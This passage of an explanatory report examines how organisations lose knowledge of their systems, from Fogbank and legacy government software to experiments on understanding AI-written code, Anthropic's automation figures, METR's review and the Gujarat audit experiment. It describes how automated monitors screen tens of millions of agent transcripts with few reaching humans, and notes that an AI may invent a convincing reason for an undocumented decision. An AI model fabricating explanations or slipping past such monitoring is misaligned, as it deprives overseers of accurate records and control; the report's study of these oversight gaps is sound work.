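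The cost of the loss is also harder to isolate here than in the other two cases. The $337 million is the full cost of running the ten systems, and agencies would still spend much of it if every original programmer were still at work. Replacing a system is also expensive, and it is risky for an agency that no longer knows everything the old one does, as AccComp found with its "luxury feature". In 2019, three of the ten agencies had no written plan for replacement. Most of the 11 critical systems on GAO's new list in 2025 still used outdated languages.

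### What exposed the loss, and who noticed

In all three cases, a demand for change exposed the gap in knowledge, much as Naur expected of dead programs. AccComp changed its software, NNSA needed a material it had stopped making, and agencies have to amend their programs when the law changes.

AccComp's managers were unaware of the danger beforehand, so simple tests of their staff might have prevented most of the trouble. NNSA had identified the danger seven years before the bad batches but still lost a year, because the people who understood the risk did not control the money or the construction schedule. Another warning would do little for an agency in that position unless somebody had the power to act on it.

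Outsiders had mixed success in detecting the losses. Finland's tax office received AccComp's reports for years while the firm's understanding declined, and it had no reason to object because the reports were correct. An auditor who had asked an accountant to explain one figure would have learned more than the tax office did from all those reports. GAO's auditors took that more direct approach at NNSA, where they interviewed officials at the laboratories and plants, toured the production sites and compared risk plans with what managers had done. They could also look further back than many of the people they interviewed. In 2000 GAO had reported that restarting disused production lines had delayed another warhead, the W87, and in 2003 it had warned that NNSA had not fixed the management problems behind this delay. In that respect GAO served as a second memory for the agency, but NNSA still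 repeated the mistake, and GAO's account of Fogbank came out after the delay.

### Failures, and knowledge that survived

These three cases are on record because something failed, so they cannot show how often organisations lose knowledge of their systems. GAO deliberately lists the systems in the worst condition, and nobody writes a history when a plant restarts production of a material without difficulty. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues acknowledge that the wider research on office software is divided. Some studies find that people lose skill when a program takes over their work, some find no loss, and others find that people replace knowledge of the task with knowledge of the software.

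AccComp is less open to the objection than the other two, since the researchers chose the firm for other reasons and came across the loss by accident. It also suggests a bias in the opposite direction, because if the firm had kept its program, the accountants would have known just as little and no researcher would have heard about it. Firms that discover such a loss also have good reason to keep quiet. So the published cases probably exaggerate how often forgetting leads to a crisis, and miss much of the forgetting that has not yet caused one. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues proposed a better test in 2018, which is to compare firms that have given up a program with similar firms that still use it.

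Some organisations do try to keep their knowledge. Los Alamos, for example, runs a classified library, the National Security Research Center, whose holdings include scientists' notebooks and blueprints of the first atomic weapons. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory (2020), its staff digitise material from the beginning of the nuclear programme onwards in six specialised labs. A magazine issue from the Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes this preservation work alongside new ways of training weapons staff. These are the laboratory's own descriptions, and they do not measure whether these efforts help its younger designers solve old problems. An archive would also have been little help with Fogbank's impurity unless somebody had happened to record what the raw materials contained.

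Pantex kept its knowledge by paying to maintain the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble. This was part of the $24 million that the plant spent on stand-by, which is slightly more than NNSA spent on fixing the production of Fogbank. The comparison is rough because the two plants do different work, but keeping a Fogbank line ready through the 1990s could easily have cost more than relearning the process did. Whether it is worth letting knowledge go depends on how long the organisation can wait when it needs that knowledge again. The Navy could wait a year, which would be too long for an organisation that had to shut down a dangerous system immediately.

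The clearest example of knowledge that survived is at AccComp's software vendor. Its consultants could explain the mismatched balance sheets when AccComp's accountants could not, even though the consultants had not been doing the firm's books. They had kept in practice because the vendor had to revise the program whenever tax law changed, train its users and answer questions from many clients. Customers paid for this work through licences and fees. Like the builders of Naur's compiler, the consultants caught an error that the people in charge of the work had missed. But the vendor had no reason to warn AccComp that its accountants were losing their skills. As Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out, a client that loses skills becomes more dependent on its supplier, which can then negotiate better terms for itself.

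## Experiments on how well people understand software that AI wrote for them

AccComp's accountants lost a skill because a program did the work for them. Programmers who use AI run a similar risk, and they also become responsible for software they did not write. Researchers have begun to test how well people understand such software, in sessions of a few hours at most. Most results suggest some loss of understanding, though the amount seems to depend on how people use the AI.

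### Debts in code, in people and in documents

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a team of students in Storey's entrepreneurship course who used generative AI to build a software product quickly. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

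Programmers have long used the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that save time now but make later changes harder. Storey distinguishes it from cognitive debt and intent debt. Cognitive debt is in people, and it grows when a team loses shared understanding faster than it rebuilds it. Intent debt is in documents, and it grows when nobody writes down the goals, limits and reasons behind a system, or when the record goes out of date.

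Suppose a shop's software refuses refunds after 30 days. If a programmer has typed the number 30 in twelve places, the shop has technical debt. If nobody on the team knows which other features depend on the rule, it has cognitive debt. If no document says whether the limit came from a law, a contract or somebody's guess, it has intent debt. The team can later tidy the code and study it to learn how it works, but may never recover the reason for the limit. Storey therefore advises teams to record the reasons for a decision when they make it.

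AI could reduce technical debt by making it easy to tidy code and write tests. Storey worries that it increases the other two kinds of debt at the same time. Much like Naur, she argues that people come to understand a program by building it. She presents this argument as a framework with one classroom story, so the evidence has to come from other sources.

### Hunting for planted errors

The most direct test is *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026). (LLMs, or large language models, are AI systems that write text and code.) The researchers analysed results from 35 students, academics and professional developers. In this crossover experiment, each person worked under every condition, so the researchers could compare the same person's results across conditions.

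Each participant read descriptions of three small programming tasks in Java: removing the last line break from a piece of text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. They solved one task by hand and one with an AI chat assistant, and did not solve the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition, and hid the purpose of the study so that nobody would memorise the code. Every solution had to pass a set of tests before the participant could move on.

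The experimenter then planted errors in the code, such as an off-by-one number or a reversed condition. There were four errors in each program the participant had produced, and five in a finished program for the third task, which the participant had never seen. Participants had to find the errors by reading, without running the code or looking anything up.

| Code | Errors found | Average time spent | Estimated seconds per error found |
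|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 |

People were about 20 percent faster on their own code than on code they had produced with AI, and found about 11 percent more of the errors. These are plain averages. Oertel and colleagues tested only the last column for statistical significance, using a model that allowed for differences between people and tasks. The gap between unseen and AI-assisted code was clear (p < 0.001). The gap between AI-assisted and hand-written code only just reached significance (p = 0.043), with a margin of error running from a saving of about 1 percent to about 38 percent. It is reasonable to conclude that writing the code helped, but how much it helped is uncertain.

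Participants took about 15 minutes to produce a program with the AI and 25 minutes without it, and spent only half a minute longer searching for errors afterwards. But they missed 20 percent of the errors in AI-assisted code, compared with 11.5 percent in code they wrote themselves. The time saved is worth it unless one of the missed errors matters.

Memory explained some of the difference. Participants said they had found 59 percent of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 percent in the AI-assisted code. Someone who remembers typing "less than" can spot a change to "less than or equal to" without knowing why it matters. But people who rated their understanding of a program higher found its errors faster, so the test probably measured some understanding as well.

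In an unplanned analysis, Oertel and colleagues measured how much of the final code came from the AI, as a sign of reliance, and how much of the task description participants had copied into their prompts, as a sign of low engagement. Participants who scored high on both measures took the longest to find errors. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who cared least about the task may have copied the most.

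The tasks were tiny, each requiring a single method (a short, self-contained block of code). The AI was also modest, a compressed version of Qwen3-32B that the researchers ran on their own hardware with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In ten trials, it never solved the grading task on the first attempt when given only the description. Participants therefore had to correct its work, which may have taught them something they would not have learned with a better model. Oertel and colleagues also consider that a better model might write code that is easier to follow because it is closer to what people expect.

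An outside auditor who opens a company's code for the first time is like a participant who had read only the description. Those participants took more than twice as long per error as people who had at least prompted an AI for the code, and 13 percent of the places they marked as errors were actually correct code, compared with about 3 percent for AI-assisted code. So even a weak understanding inside the company may be better than an outsider's first reading, and auditors will need time with the code or with the people who know it.

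### Learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers who use AI still learn from the work. They recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They gave everyone two tasks that required Trio. Half could ask an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and supply a full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

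The AI group scored lower by 4.15 points out of 27 (p = 0.010). The averages were 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without, according to InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so a typical person without AI would have outscored roughly three-quarters of the AI group. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which was not a statistically significant difference. The group without AI learned more despite completing less, as four of its 26 members did not finish the second task in time.

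The largest gap was in questions about debugging, the skill of finding and fixing faults, which people need when AI-written code goes wrong. Shen and Tamkin attribute the gap to the errors that people without AI ran into and had to fix themselves.

They also watched screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had worked:

- Four people had the assistant write everything. They were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39 percent on the quiz.
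- Four relied on it repeatedly to find and fix errors. They took 31 minutes and averaged 24 percent.
- Seven asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors. They took 22 minutes and averaged 65 percent, close to the group without AI.
- Two had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. They averaged 86 percent.

The other users fell into two more groups, one with low scores and one with high scores. Both groups are so small that the figures are only suggestive, and programmers who ask more questions may be more curious and learn more anyway. Still, an AI system seems to help people who ask it questions, which fits the objection to Naur that it can do part of what a program's builders did when they answered questions.

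Shen and Tamkin did the work at Anthropic, which sells an AI coding assistant, so the main finding ran against their employer's commercial interest. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience. In two early trials, a quarter to a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, so an employer who wants to test what staff can do without AI may have to supervise them.

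### Answering questions about one's own program

A coding agent is an AI system that edits a user's files directly, whereas a chatbot only answers in text. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) compared the two by having 54 computer science students each build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. The agent wrote and changed the code for its users. The chatbot could not see the code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so its users had to write most of the code themselves. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

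Agent users built better games in less time. They then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions, and scored more than 0.8 standard deviations below the chatbot users (p < 0.002). Agent users who accepted changes without reviewing them averaged 62 percent, while those who approved changes file by file averaged 78 percent, still below the chatbot group's average. The file-by-file reviewers had also done slightly better on a test of background knowledge, so careful review may not explain the whole difference.

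Two further results make the loss look less serious. Agent users did worse on questions about which pieces of code their program contained and what those pieces were for, but not clearly worse on questions about what would happen if a piece changed. Of these skills, predicting the effect of a change is the closest to what Naur meant by having the theory of a program. Balepur and colleagues also asked everyone to extend their game using only the chatbot, and the agent users did about as well as the others. The researchers' explanation is that the agent had left its users with better code to build on, which offset their weaker understanding of it.

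Students in the agent group knew that they understood less but still preferred the agent. One said that he rarely reviewed its changes, although he expected this to hurt him in the long run. If this is typical, telling programmers about the loss of understanding will not be enough to change how they work.

### Smaller studies with weaker results

In a study by Alakmeh and colleagues, summarised by Oertel and colleagues, 21 participants showed no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. A study that small can easily miss an effect like the one Shen and Tamkin found. Alakmeh and colleagues also found that, among the AI users, those who let the AI direct the work did well while they had it, but struggled to explain their work or apply it to a new task.

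Qiao and colleagues, whose study Oertel and colleagues also summarise, had 15 people work on an existing program with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The participants performed better with Copilot but understood the program no better. Those who often checked the results did understand more. Copilot did not lower comprehension, perhaps because the participants had not written the program themselves in either condition, so they had no understanding from writing it to lose.

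Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that people who hand over the writing of new code to AI tend to know less about that code straight afterwards, and that those who delegate most tend to know least. They are much weaker evidence that people can no longer change the software safely.

### What programmers report from their own work

Programmers have written a lot about this in blogs and company articles. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026, most of them articles by practitioners. Storey co-wrote the review, and its sources include her own blog posts, so it is not independent support for her framework.

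The writers describe colleagues who cannot explain code they have just added to a product. Nobody notices this lack of understanding while the tests pass, but it becomes apparent when somebody has to change the code or deal with a failure. One writer claims that a ten-minute repair then becomes a four-hour investigation. Others report that reviews get shallower because there is too much code to read, that only a few people end up understanding the whole system, and that newcomers take longer to learn it because their colleagues cannot explain it.

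One writer on intent debt points out that when an engineer leaves, her reasons survive in notes, messages and people's memories, whereas the context of an AI session is gone when the session ends. But a company can save the session. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) reports on two expert meetings at which people from industry said they increasingly keep prompts and records of the AI's steps along with the code. An auditor might learn more from these than from a human programmer's sparse notes, provided the company keeps them and somebody can find the important parts.

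The writers disagree about whether AI has created a new problem or amplified an old one. Two writers cited by Tavantzis and colleagues call cognitive debt a human problem or a bad engineering habit that AI makes worse. A third accepts that the problem is old but thinks its scale is new. Nobody Tavantzis and colleagues quote on this point blames AI alone, and Storey herself notes that developers have always copied code they did not fully understand.

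The experiments settle only part of this dispute. Shen and Tamkin assigned people to the two groups at random, so AI very probably caused the lower scores in their study. But they compared using AI only with writing code by hand, and programmers also copy code from websites and take over programs from colleagues. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people understood AI-assisted code much better than code they had never seen. A company may therefore lose understanding if AI replaces code its staff would have written, but perhaps not if it replaces software the company would have bought from a supplier.

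The proposed remedies include small changes that a person can review in one sitting, written records of decisions, and a rule that nobody may add code they cannot explain. One writer suggests a quarterly check in which two engineers each try to explain the files that change most often. AccComp's managers never made such a check. Tavantzis and colleagues found these ideas in practitioners' writing and did not test them. They also warn that these practitioners may be unusually keen on AI or unusually sceptical of it, so the review cannot show how common these problems are.

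### Teams, large systems, long periods and AI models

These experiments measured what individuals understand, but an organisation can function when each person understands only part of a system, as long as someone understands each part it needs to change. A team might prevent gaps by having one member study each AI-written change, but the gaps could grow if everyone assumes that somebody else has done so. Tavantzis and colleagues say that researchers still need to develop and validate ways to measure what a team understands.

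The programs were also short enough to read in minutes. Some of Oertel and colleagues' participants saw little difference in how well they understood such short programs, but expected the difference to grow with program size. That seems likely for a program like Naur's 200,000-line monitoring system, which is too large to relearn in an afternoon, but none of these experiments tested it.

It is also unclear what happens over years. Participants answered questions about their code soon after producing it, when those who had written it by hand could still remember it. Their advantage might shrink as they forget, or grow if people who never work through hard problems become worse at learning new systems. Balepur and colleagues suggest testing people repeatedly over a series of projects, which would help distinguish these possibilities.

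The findings are hardest to extend from ordinary software to AI models. A programmer can read the instructions in a Java method, but a large AI model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Its builders may therefore lack a full theory of it even if they wrote all the training code themselves. The experiments apply more directly to the ordinary software used to train a model, test it and restrict its use. AI increasingly writes this software at the companies that build such models. An engineer who accepts a testing program without understanding it may trust a safety result that the program calculated wrongly. None of these experiments measured how often that happens, or whether an outside auditor would notice.

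## What AI companies report about their own knowledge, staff and records

Frontier AI companies publish a lot about how much of their work AI does, but almost nothing about how well their staff understand the results. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, and the most detailed are from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### Claude's share of the code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's shared codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counted the lines of production code that it could attribute to Claude. It calls the figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and people did not type all of the remaining ones.

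Other figures from the company differ, partly because they cover different things. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. In January 2026 a spokesperson gave Fortune (2026) a company-wide range of 70 to 90 percent. Fortune also mentions a study in *Science*, which found that AI had written about 29 percent of the Python functions that US programmers posted on GitHub. Outsiders can check that estimate because they can download the code, but they can't repeat Anthropic's count without its permission.

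In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. But the quantity itself makes the code harder to understand, because an engineer who reads all of it in the same number of hours has an eighth as long for each line. Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck.

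Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed code change before it can be merged. In a retrospective test, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This improves safety, but engineers may learn less when one AI system finds a fault and another repairs it. Shen and Tamkin attributed much of what their participants learned without AI to fixing errors themselves.

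Anthropic also asks whether another engineer could understand Claude's code and build on it. Many of its staff think the code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though some disagree. These are opinions about the code's readability, and Anthropic reports no test of whether engineers can explain it.

One Anthropic employee wrote that when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another missed asking colleagues for help with scripts, because each favour had created "a little mutual awareness". That awareness is part of institutional memory, like the helpline agent's sense of which source to consult, and people who stop asking one another for help may stop learning who knows what. Anthropic chose these quotations from internal discussions, so they do not show how common such feelings are.

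### How Anthropic built its automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as code. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI does none of a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

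Anthropic took its data from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* adds that in July 2026 researchers sampled 20 percent of activities each week and an agent built on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Anthropic's own models then rated how far AI had automated the work.

By August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5, so at least 64 percent was at the "collaborates" level. Anthropic also compared the tasks with a set from January and found no increase in entirely new work done by people. If staff handed old tasks to Claude and took up new ones, an index that covered only the old tasks would exaggerate how much AI does.

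Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for measuring how much of this work AI leads, and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky. Relying on written records may also bias the ratings. An agent leaves a full transcript, but an engineer who spends a morning thinking may leave a two-line message, so a rater could give the agent too much credit. Anthropic or an outside evaluator could check for this bias by having engineers rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

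Even a perfectly accurate index would show only who did the work. Suppose two engineers each ask Claude to rewrite a program that filters training data. One studies the result until she can explain every rule, and the other merges it after seeing that the tests pass. Both tasks count as AL4. AccComp's accountants would also have kept scoring high on this scale as their understanding declined.

Several months before Anthropic's index appeared, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argued in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly tests of what models can do, may miss the wider consequences of automation, such as whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety. The index improves on such tests because it covers real work, but it does not measure those consequences either. According to Raj, Anthropic warned that AI's growing role could make its systems harder for people to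 understand or control.

### Newer figures from an outside evaluator

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had let METR see internal data and interview staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly to AI assisting researchers rather than working alone.

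Staff gave much higher figures for their own productivity. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff using an earlier model had been about four times. A company's staff can produce far more code without its models improving as quickly, because progress may also have to wait for computing power or decisions. Even so, such a large gap is a reason not to treat self-reports as a measure of progress, and METR called them hard to interpret.

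thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post that quotes METR at length, gives METR's summary of the data it saw. This included counts of staff, lines of code, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews. It also included estimates of how much progress was due to particular people, which could show how much the company depends on them. No item in the summary was a test of what staff understand.

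### Staff who leave

Little public data exists on staff turnover at AI companies. In 2025 SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that studies employment data, estimated that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. These figures cover staff in general, not safety researchers specifically, and they predate the events of 2026.

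Growth can weaken a company's institutional memory even when few people leave. If a company of 1,000 people keeps 80 percent of them for two years and grows to 3,000, only 800 of its staff, or 27 percent, were there when it made its earlier decisions. Newer staff can learn from those 800 people only if the 800 have time to teach them.

Individual resignations have drawn more attention. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes how Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a resignation post in September 2026. A public resignation can reveal why somebody left, but it rarely shows what only that person knew or whether a successor learned it in time. Without such details, a list of departures is weak evidence of lost knowledge, even though Benkard's work and the study of ambulance companies suggest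 that turnover can be a major cause of it.

Some researchers who leave AI companies take their knowledge to an auditor. METR, for example, has recruited from both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A former insider is likely to know which internal measurements the staff trust and which colleague to ask about a failed training run. In a study with about 15 interviews, that could greatly affect what the evaluator finds.

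When a researcher leaves an AI company for METR, the company loses her experience, so the move shifts knowledge from one organisation to the other. The total knowledge grows only if she trains a successor before leaving or teaches colleagues at METR afterwards. Her knowledge of particular systems also goes out of date, confidentiality may stop her from using some of it, and she may share her old employer's blind spots.

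Knowledge may be concentrated in a few people. METR believed that the two Anthropic employees who helped it most were also the two who knew most about measuring how much AI speeds up research. If both resigned, Anthropic would still have the data, but METR or another evaluator might find it much harder to learn how to interpret them.

### What companies record and what they publish

A system card is a document that a company publishes with a new model to describe the model's abilities, risks and testing. Cards can preserve details that people would otherwise forget. For example, the card for Claude Opus 4.7 explains how Anthropic surveyed its staff in March. Cards also give auditors a dated record to compare with a company's later account. According to thezvi, the card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks before METR published its estimate of roughly two times.

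A company may know more than it publishes. Anthropic wrote a public and a private version of its August 2026 risk report, which assesses the dangers of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. In the public version, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

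KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". The difference between 1.97 and "not yet" two is tiny, but it matters because a factor of two was the line Anthropic was discussing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In five years' time, someone with only the public version would think Anthropic had been surer than it was.

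METR's public findings are also incomplete. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, and accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. His second reason is serious, but the redactions mean that METR's staff hold knowledge they cannot share publicly, so outsiders could lose it if those people left.

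Disclosure by AI companies appears to have become worse. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on what they make public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, though the two are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed some of their criteria. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release.

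A company that keeps excellent records may score low because it publishes none of them, and a high score doesn't prove that a company's records are accurate. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares AI companies' disclosures to a world in which Walmart had to publish its accounts but nobody audited them.

Inside the companies, the problem may be too many records. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked their actions beforehand, and another system examined them afterwards, flagging roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passing about 50 of the most urgent cases to people. Business Today gives the flagged share as one or two per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. On these figures, the system sends people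 about one case for every one or two million transcripts. Engineers presumably read some of their own agents' work too, but people can learn what most of the transcripts contain only if AI searches them.

### Keeping retired models

AI companies regularly withdraw old models from use. In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it will keep the weights (the numbers set during training) of every model it has publicly released. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to keep the answers.

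The weights are worth keeping for much the same reason that samples of the original Fogbank would have been. A researcher who suspects that an old model had a hidden fault can run it again, even on tests that did not exist when the company released it, provided that somebody has also kept software that can load it. Comparisons with the past also depend on old models. METR, for example, needed scores for Anthropic's earlier models to estimate a change of pace.

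But the weights don't show why the builders did what they did. Suppose a retired model refuses certain questions about chemistry. A researcher can run it to find out which questions it refuses, but not whether the builders intended this, what they had tried before, or which warning sign led them to do it. Those answers were in experiment logs, discussions and people's heads. Naur's second team misjudged a design even with the annotated code in front of it, and weights are far harder to read.

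Interviewing the people who trained a model, before they leave, would fill more of this gap than interviewing the model. A model does not remember its training the way an engineer remembers a project, and it may give a plausible answer that is wrong. Its answers are a useful record of its behaviour, but the people who trained it can better explain their own decisions.

### Whether AI could serve as the memory

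AI may also improve institutional memory. An AI system can answer questions about code, write the documentation that developers tend to neglect, and search years of messages for the discussion behind a decision. It might have pointed out the facilities that Naur's second team kept overlooking.

For Anthropic's automation index, Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks from records that no employee would have had time to read. Anthropic also describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

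In a statement that Hyperdimensional quotes, OpenAI said that its researchers used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of GPT-5.3-Codex. It said Codex also built applications that helped them see precisely how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier models. If this is accurate, AI gave the researchers knowledge about their model that they might not otherwise have had.

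These cases suggest that Naur's view that nobody can revive a program from documents alone is too strong, at least for finding and repairing faults. However, companies that sell the systems chose these successes. Claude could find a faulty setting by experiment, but that doesn't explain why somebody chose it. If nobody wrote down the reason, the company has what Storey calls intent debt, and an AI system may invent a convincing reason.

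A company that depends on AI for its memory needs that AI to be available and trustworthy. If it has to switch a model off because it may be unsafe, the company could lose its best source of information about its own systems during the emergency. Staff who can always ask the AI may also grow careless, as AccComp's accountants perhaps did with their program's explanations.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published evidence that shows whether people with an AI guide understand a system better after its builders leave. A company could test this when engineers are about to resign or change teams. An evaluator would ask them why they made 50 design decisions and seal their answers. Some months later, engineers new to the system would try to explain the same decisions and make a change that depends on them. Half would have AI and the company's records, and half only the records. The evaluator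 would count the correct explanations, the confident wrong ones and the faults in each change. The 50 decisions should include some that nobody documented, to test whether the AI reports that the reason is missing. A later round without AI would show how much the engineers had learned.

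## What audit in other industries shows about independence and skill

In many industries, companies must have an outside audit but choose and pay the auditor themselves. An auditor who wants to keep the client therefore has a reason to write a favourable report. An experiment on factory pollution in India measured how much difference this makes. The histories of Enron, the credit-rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX show what can go wrong on a larger scale. Research on accountants suggests that auditors can also lose their skill.

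### A field experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gas, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report, but the plants hired and paid them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

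Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit. They put about half, chosen at random, under a new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
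- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the original readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the same engineers to a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors.

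Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles. The engineers found that 59 percent exceeded it. Auditors also placed 73 percent of plants just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19 percent. Real readings would have been more scattered, so the auditors had evidently invented many of theirs. The paper's estimates for all pollutants together give these approximate shares:

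| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes this as a 28 percent cut in air and water pollution, although the original paper found no clear change in air pollution.

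The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties if their pollution was reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was slightly over. The size of the average improvement is less certain than the drop in false reporting. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

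Because the researchers chose the plants at random, the two groups should have differed only by chance before the reform, so the reform very probably caused the later differences. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported fewer compliant readings under the new one, so the change was not simply due to more honest auditors signing up for the new system. The firms could measure pollution accurately and did so when they had good reason to, which suggests that the problem in Gujarat was a lack of independence rather than a lack of competence.

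The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. There is suggestive evidence for two of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, though the researchers had not randomised its timing. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at plants under the old system after an unexpected recheck. Duflo and colleagues think the parts support one another. If a plant still chose its auditor, the auditor might just keep the extra money from a higher fee, and if the fee were too low, even a randomly assigned auditor could not afford to take the readings. A regulator who copied only the central fund therefore couldn't count on an 80 percent drop.

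Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They warned that the effect might fade if the engineers doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors. In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment across the state, using software to assign auditors to plants. The new rules also include a set fee and rechecks, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that funded the evaluation. 3ie attributes the reform partly to unusual local conditions, namely that a court had ordered the audits and that the plants, auditors and regulator all agreed the audits were not working. Neither J-PAL nor 3ie reports whether false reporting fell as much across the state as in the experiment.

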